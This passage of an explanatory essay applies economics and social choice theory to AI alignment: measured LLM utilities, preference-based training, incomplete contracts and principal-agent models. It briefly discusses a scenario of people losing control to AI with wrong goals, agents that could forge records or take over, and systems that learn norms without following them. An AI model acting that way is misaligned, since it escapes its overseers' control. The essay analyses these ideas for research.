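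The result that got most attention concerned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody put the trade to it in those terms. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

and worked out where the curves matched. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in *b* means that ten lives in one country count as much as one in the other. If *a* is 0.5, the same difference means a hundred lives. They report that the curves often fit very well, but the exchange rate is sensitive to small errors in them.

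Critics doubted that answers to such questions reveal stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the results of surveys of models' cultural values could change a good deal with the format of the questions. They recommended routine checks before drawing conclusions from such surveys. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, so they asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the answers. But averaging makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between the two outcomes, when it may not be responding to the outcomes at all.

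Psychologists had found something similar in people, who may choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Economists usually prefer to watch what people do when something is at stake, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried this with seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that the models' choices were coherent, since fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of new choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome that ranked high in the model's earlier choices and one with an outcome that ranked low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece was written for.

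| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Told to make a strong effort or not told | 77% |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

The models could evidently write better when asked to, but offering them outcomes they had "preferred" made no detectable difference. They did write worse when the work would, for example, fund something harmful, probably because developers had trained them to avoid harm. However, the prize was imaginary, and a model's values could affect what it does without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave on donations and which requests they refused. So the ranking that Mazeika and colleagues measured is real, at least within one format, but it is weak evidence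 that a model will work towards the highest-ranked outcomes.

### Should alignment be about preferences?

Lambert has a more basic objection to using utility theory in training. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, a single number can represent how much they value each outcome. Developers rely on this result when they give each answer one score. But Lambert thinks annotators' preferences meet essentially none of the conditions. Their preferences change while they work and depend on how the question is framed. They also judge tone, honesty and length at once, and the reward model has to combine these judgments into one number.

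Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024) go further and reject preferences as the goal of alignment. They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values can't be put on a common scale. Utility theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, since a sadist with consistent preferences satisfies it. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

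This fits how we judge professionals. A patient may prefer to hear that a lump is nothing to worry about, but a good doctor orders the test. Relying on standards doesn't remove the need for social choice theory, because people will disagree about the standards too, and someone has to decide what happens when negotiation fails. Developers have partly adopted this approach in documents like the Model Spec, though they mostly write the standards themselves.

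### Contracts with gaps

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, applied this work to AI.

A designer can't write a reward that covers everything people care about, just as Williamson's supplier couldn't get a contract that covered everything that might go wrong. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract never mentions vases, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes isn't penalized for breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on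 the norms and institutions around a contract.

In a well-known result, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when part of a job is hard to measure, a strong reward for the rest can make things worse. Suppose a building needs five hours of sweeping, worth $200 to its owner, and five hours of checking for leaks, worth $500. The owner can measure only the sweeping. A caretaker paid by the hour swept will sweep for ten hours, and the owner gets $200 of value. On a flat wage, the caretaker might as well do both jobs, and the owner gets $700.

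The diagnosis applies quite well to AI, because a system trained on whatever is easy to score may neglect everything else. The proposed cure, a flat wage, works badly for AI. It works for caretakers because they bring a conscience and a reputation to the job, but a training process can't learn from a reward that is the same for every answer.

Language models have also filled many of the gaps in a way that contract theory didn't suggest. Mazeika and colleagues recall that earlier researchers worried about a robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Models trained on huge amounts of text turned out to have learned a great deal about what people expect, and many researchers then worried less about teaching AI human values. Mazeika and colleagues think those researchers relaxed too soon, because a system can learn the norms without being disposed to follow them.

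### What the agency models leave out

In a 2019 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson used agency theory to question the danger in a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Hanson pointed out that economists had studied disloyal agents for decades, and that their models didn't show the problem becoming catastrophic when the agents are smarter than the people they work for. Agents typically gain "agency rents", meaning they earn somewhat more than the work requires.

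For example, suppose a salesperson closes a deal 80 percent of the time with effort that costs them $20, and 40 percent of the time without it. The employer sees only whether the deal closed. A $50 bonus is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, since the effort raises the expected bonus from $20 to $40. The salesperson then earns $40 on average for $20 of effort, so the rent is $20.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed these models in 2020 and replied that they mostly assume away the case people fear. The models seldom include an agent far more capable than its principal, and they usually assume that the principal knows what the agent might do and can enforce the contract. The salesperson can only choose whether to work, not forge the sales records or take over the company, so we can't use the model to estimate how likely either would be.

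Hanson was right to ask why alignment researchers expected something that a large literature had not found. But a model can't provide evidence against an outcome that its assumptions exclude. Carlier and Davidson's criticism leaves open whether the danger is real.

### What specialists want newcomers to know

Alignment researchers have often welcomed formal tools for showing them choices they hadn't noticed making. *Reinventing LLM alignment*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that what looks like a mere assumption in RLHF "has an entire subfield around it". Halpern and colleagues, who know social choice theory well, warn that classical voting theory misses two things about alignment. First, a reward model has to generalise from a few comparisons to questions and answers nobody has seen. Second, users interact only with the language model trained on the reward model, so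 the reward model's good properties may not carry over to what they use.

Lambert's complaints are more practical. Companies buy preference data through contracts that may cost around $500,000, and often throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Annotators judge answers using pages of instructions that outsiders hardly ever see. These instructions could easily matter more than the choice between Borda and Copeland. He adds that companies keep so much of this private that nobody outside can check whether a finished model reflects the instructions.

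Coase expected specialists to learn the techniques that outsiders brought to their field and then outdo the outsiders. In alignment this may happen faster, because AI systems can now do much of the mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. AI systems have since proved research-level theorems. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that AI models helped with the ideas and the writing of their survey.

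Nobody has yet measured the effect on newcomers, so what follows is an inference. Newcomers who mainly prove theorems about training rules will probably find that skill less scarce than it was even in 2024. Knowing which assumptions hold in practice should become more valuable, and that depends on details such as how many people label each pair of answers and what they are instructed to look for.
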